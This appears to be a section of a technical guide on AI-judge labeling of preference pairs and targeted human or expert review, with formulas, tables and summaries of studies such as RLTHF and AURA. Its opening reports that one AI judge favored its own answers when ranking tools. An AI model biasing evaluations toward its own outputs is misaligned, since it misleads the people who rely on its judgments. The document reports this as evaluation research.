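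In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), AI judges mostly agreed with medical specialists on which tool was best but ordered the others differently. The correlation between their rankings and the specialists' (1 is identical, 0 is no relation) was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which favored its own answers. For the pooled judges, it was −0.07.

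One specialist may not settle a hard medical pair either, because another may disagree. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that, on complex questions of diagnosis and safety, AI models agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

### When an AI judge labels first

If an AI judge labels every pair for about a cent, people become the reviewers, and even an ordinary rater is now the expensive option. Let s be the share of pairs that people relabel, r their accuracy on those pairs, and c the judge's accuracy on the same pairs. Then

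change in accuracy = s × (r − c)

In the table, the judge is right 75% of the time overall and people relabel 10% of the pairs. The last column shows what happens if the team reverses the judge's labels on those pairs without asking anyone.

| Pairs selected | Judge's accuracy on them | Rater right 70% | Expert right 90% | Labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 75% | −0.5 points | +1.5 points | −5.0 points |
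| By a signal that finds errors half the time | 50% | +2.0 points | +4.0 points | 0 |
| By a signal that finds errors 70% of the time | 30% | +4.0 points | +6.0 points | +4.0 points |

Human review adds the most where the signal shows that a label is as likely to be wrong as right. If 70% of the labels a signal flags are wrong, reversing the flagged labels is free and as accurate as asking an ordinary rater.

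The random row illustrates Gehrmann's argument that automated metrics and reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the best human labels can improve them further. Gehrmann cites other studies for this, but the paper's own test of summaries complicates it. In that test, a smaller model trained on human judgments of the same kind matched people better than any of the AI judges did (correlation 0.59, against 0.50 at most). A model trained on many ordinary labels could therefore still beat a general-purpose judge on a narrow task.

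The other rows suggest another exception, since a rater who is right 70% of the time helps wherever the judge is right less often. This only works if the raters don't share the judge's mistakes, but MultiPref found evidence that AI judges lean toward the crowd. An expert is therefore a safer reviewer than the table's 20-point difference in accuracy implies.

#### Finding the judge's weak spots

An LLM judge's stated confidence is a bad signal for choosing which items to send to experts. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) asked a judge to predict rolls of weighted three-sided dice from written descriptions. With no information about a die, the judge's average confidence was 91 out of 100. With a vague hint, confidence dropped to 0.4, although the errors were the same size. With a precise description, the predictions were nearly perfect, but confidence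 was only 15. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) instead uses the probability that the model assigns to its chosen verdict. It accepts high-probability verdicts and escalates the rest.

Lail also argues that teams should escalate the items on which the judge has a poor estimate of what experts think, not those on which experts really disagree. Lail tested this on 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 human labels each, sending 10% of the pairs for more labels. Choosing pairs by the quality of the judge's estimate removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 when the choice also counted real disagreement. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels removed 14.3. That rule is easy to apply, but it can't be used to choose between pairs that have the same number of labels.

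In *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), one model labeled images and text, a second estimated the chance that each label was wrong, and people reviewed the labels it rated most likely to be wrong. On most datasets, models trained on the resulting labels performed within 2% of models trained on human labels, with up to 90% less human labeling. Models were usually better at finding errors in another model's labels than in their own. The tasks had known answers, unlike most preference pairs.

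*AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) used preference pairs with people's votes from public chatbot comparisons. Its method estimates whether the AI judge agrees with people on each pair, and applies what it learns from checked pairs to similar ones. On coding questions, it raised one judge's agreement with people from 63.6% to 66.9%. Agreement still reached 66.4% when the pairs to check were picked at random, so careful selection added only half a point. Most of the benefit came from generalizing to similar pairs, and without that step agreement fell to 53.4%.

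The reviewer can be another AI. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a reward model for most scores and call a stronger, more expensive judge only when the reward model is uncertain.

### RLTHF and its 6%

The best-known result for targeted review of AI labels comes from Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML. Their method works in rounds:

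1. An AI judge, GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o mini, labels every pair from a short description of the task and criteria.
2. The team trains a reward model on these labels, computes the margin of every pair and sorts the pairs from highest to lowest margin.
3. The sorted margins form a curve with two bends. Pairs before the upper bend have high margins, and their labels are mostly right. Pairs after the lower bend have labels that are often wrong.
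4. The team reverses the labels with the most negative margins without asking anyone. The cutoff is the margin at the upper bend with its sign changed, so the model must contradict a label about as strongly as it supports the reliable ones.
5. People label pairs starting from that cutoff.
6. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels with high margins. It leaves out many of the middling pairs, and the process returns to step 2.

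Step 4 applies the reversal from the table above, which uses none of the annotation budget, and step 5 sends people only the pairs for which reversal is risky. To reduce human labeling further, the researchers ran the rounds on a random quarter of each dataset and had the final reward model label the rest.

The experiments used HH-RLHF, with 161,000 training pairs, and OpenAI's TL;DR, with 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. With GPT-4o's labels as the starting point, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy on test pairs from 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF, and human labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0% on TL;DR. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs raised accuracy far less. Chatbots trained on the resulting data also did slightly better than those trained on the full set of human labels. They won 58.1% of comparisons with a baseline on HH-RLHF, compared with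 55.7% for full human labeling, and 62.3% on TL;DR, compared with 60.2%.

Besides selecting pairs, the researchers repeated the human labels and left out doubtful AI ones. In a test that started from GPT-4o mini's labels on HH-RLHF, five rounds of human labels raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7% with both of these steps, but only to 75.8% with neither.

#### Who supplied the human labels

The researchers collected no new human labels for this study. When the method required one, they used the label already in the dataset. Before the experiments, they had trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that the model's predictions contradicted, 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They treated the edited labels as correct in every experiment.

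Xu and colleagues defend this step by noting that both datasets contain many mistakes, and chatbots trained on the edited labels did better than those trained on the originals. But the step makes the 6% to 7% hard to apply to a real project. The simulated reviewer was never wrong by the study's standard, whereas the people who originally labeled HH-RLHF matched that standard on only 75% of pairs, about as often as GPT-4o. Asking the same kind of rater again could therefore have added very little. The standard also came partly from a reward model, so it probably contained patterns that another reward model could easily learn.

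The study also does not show whether experts are better than crowdworkers. It compared AI labels alone, AI labels plus random human labels, AI labels plus targeted human labels, and human labels throughout. All the human labels came from the same datasets. The 6% to 7% is the share of pairs that needed a human label.

Claru, which sells expert annotation, has turned this into a finding about expertise. Its *Why Crowdsourced RLHF Fails for Code and Math Models* cites RLTHF as showing that experts need only 6% to 7% as many pairs as crowdworkers for an equally good reward model, and uses the figure to argue that experts can be cheaper overall. It also gets the paper's first author and title wrong, expanding the name to "Transformative Human Feedback". Even if experts did need so few pairs, Claru says they charge 50 to 100 times more, so the labeling alone would cost three to seven times as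 much.

### A small blind sample before choosing

All these choices depend on a team's own values of p, d and f, and on how much of its error is systematic. It can estimate them from a small sample:

1. Draw pairs at random from the real work. A sample of suspicious pairs would make the raters look worse than they are.
2. Have three ordinary raters label each pair independently.
3. Have an expert label each pair blind, without the raters' choices or any AI verdict. He and colleagues also mixed pairs chosen for different reasons into one shuffled list, so that the experts couldn't guess why a pair was there.
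4. Give the first rater's labels to a different reviewer, who checks them in the usual way. Comparing the reviewer's decisions with the blind labels gives d and f.

To estimate a proportion p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, a team needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ e²

pairs. For p = 0.7 and a margin of five points, that is 323. The share of errors a reviewer catches needs a larger sample, because only the pairs with a wrong label count toward it. With 400 pairs, the running case gives these margins:

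| Quantity | Value | Labels it rests on | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater accuracy (p) | 0.70 | 400 | ±4.5 points |
| Errors the reviewer corrects (d) | 0.60 | 120 wrong labels | ±9 points |
| Right labels the reviewer overturns (f) | 0.05 | 280 right labels | ±2.6 points |

These margins are calculated as if the blind labels were correct. If the expert is right only 90% of the time, a rater at p = 0.7 will match the expert on 66% of pairs, and the team must correct for this using the earlier formula for two groups of unequal accuracy. To learn the expert's accuracy, the team can have a second expert label some of the same pairs blind. Two experts who are each right 90% of the time and err independently agree on 82% of pairs.

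The pairs on which all three raters contradict the expert are the best place to look for systematic error. If all errors are random, about 23 of 400 pairs will fall into this group, and the expert will be wrong on more than half of them. With the trapped pairs from the earlier example, the group will contain about 38. A second expert should check all of them, discuss any differences with the first, and look for what the raters' real mistakes have in common. Some of the excess over 23 may arise only because certain pairs are harder than others.

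Suppose the experts notice that many of these pairs contain an invented source. The team then counts every such pair in the sample, including those the raters got right, and finds about 60. The first rater mislabeled about 42 of them, so about 35% of the 120 wrong labels are systematic errors.

The same sample can test the signals. For each signal, the team checks what share of the flagged labels is wrong and how many of the wrong labels it flags. If a signal flags 40 of the 400 pairs, the share of errors among them is uncertain by about 15 percentage points, so only large differences between signals will show. A team that picks a rule this way should confirm it on other pairs. *JEV-as-a-Judge* kept a pilot set of 642 items separate from its test set, with no source questions in common.

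At k = 7, with reviews at half the price of labels from scratch, the 400-pair sample costs as much as 5,400 ordinary labels: 1,200 for the ordinary votes, 2,800 for the blind labels and 1,400 for the reviews. That is nearly all of the 6,000-label budget used in earlier examples. At $2.80 per label, it is about $15,000, or 3% of a $500,000 contract. A team with the 6,000-label budget could use 100 pairs for 1,350 labels, which gives p to within nine points. That is enough to distinguish raters who are right 55% of the time from those who are right 80% of the time, but not 65% from 75%.
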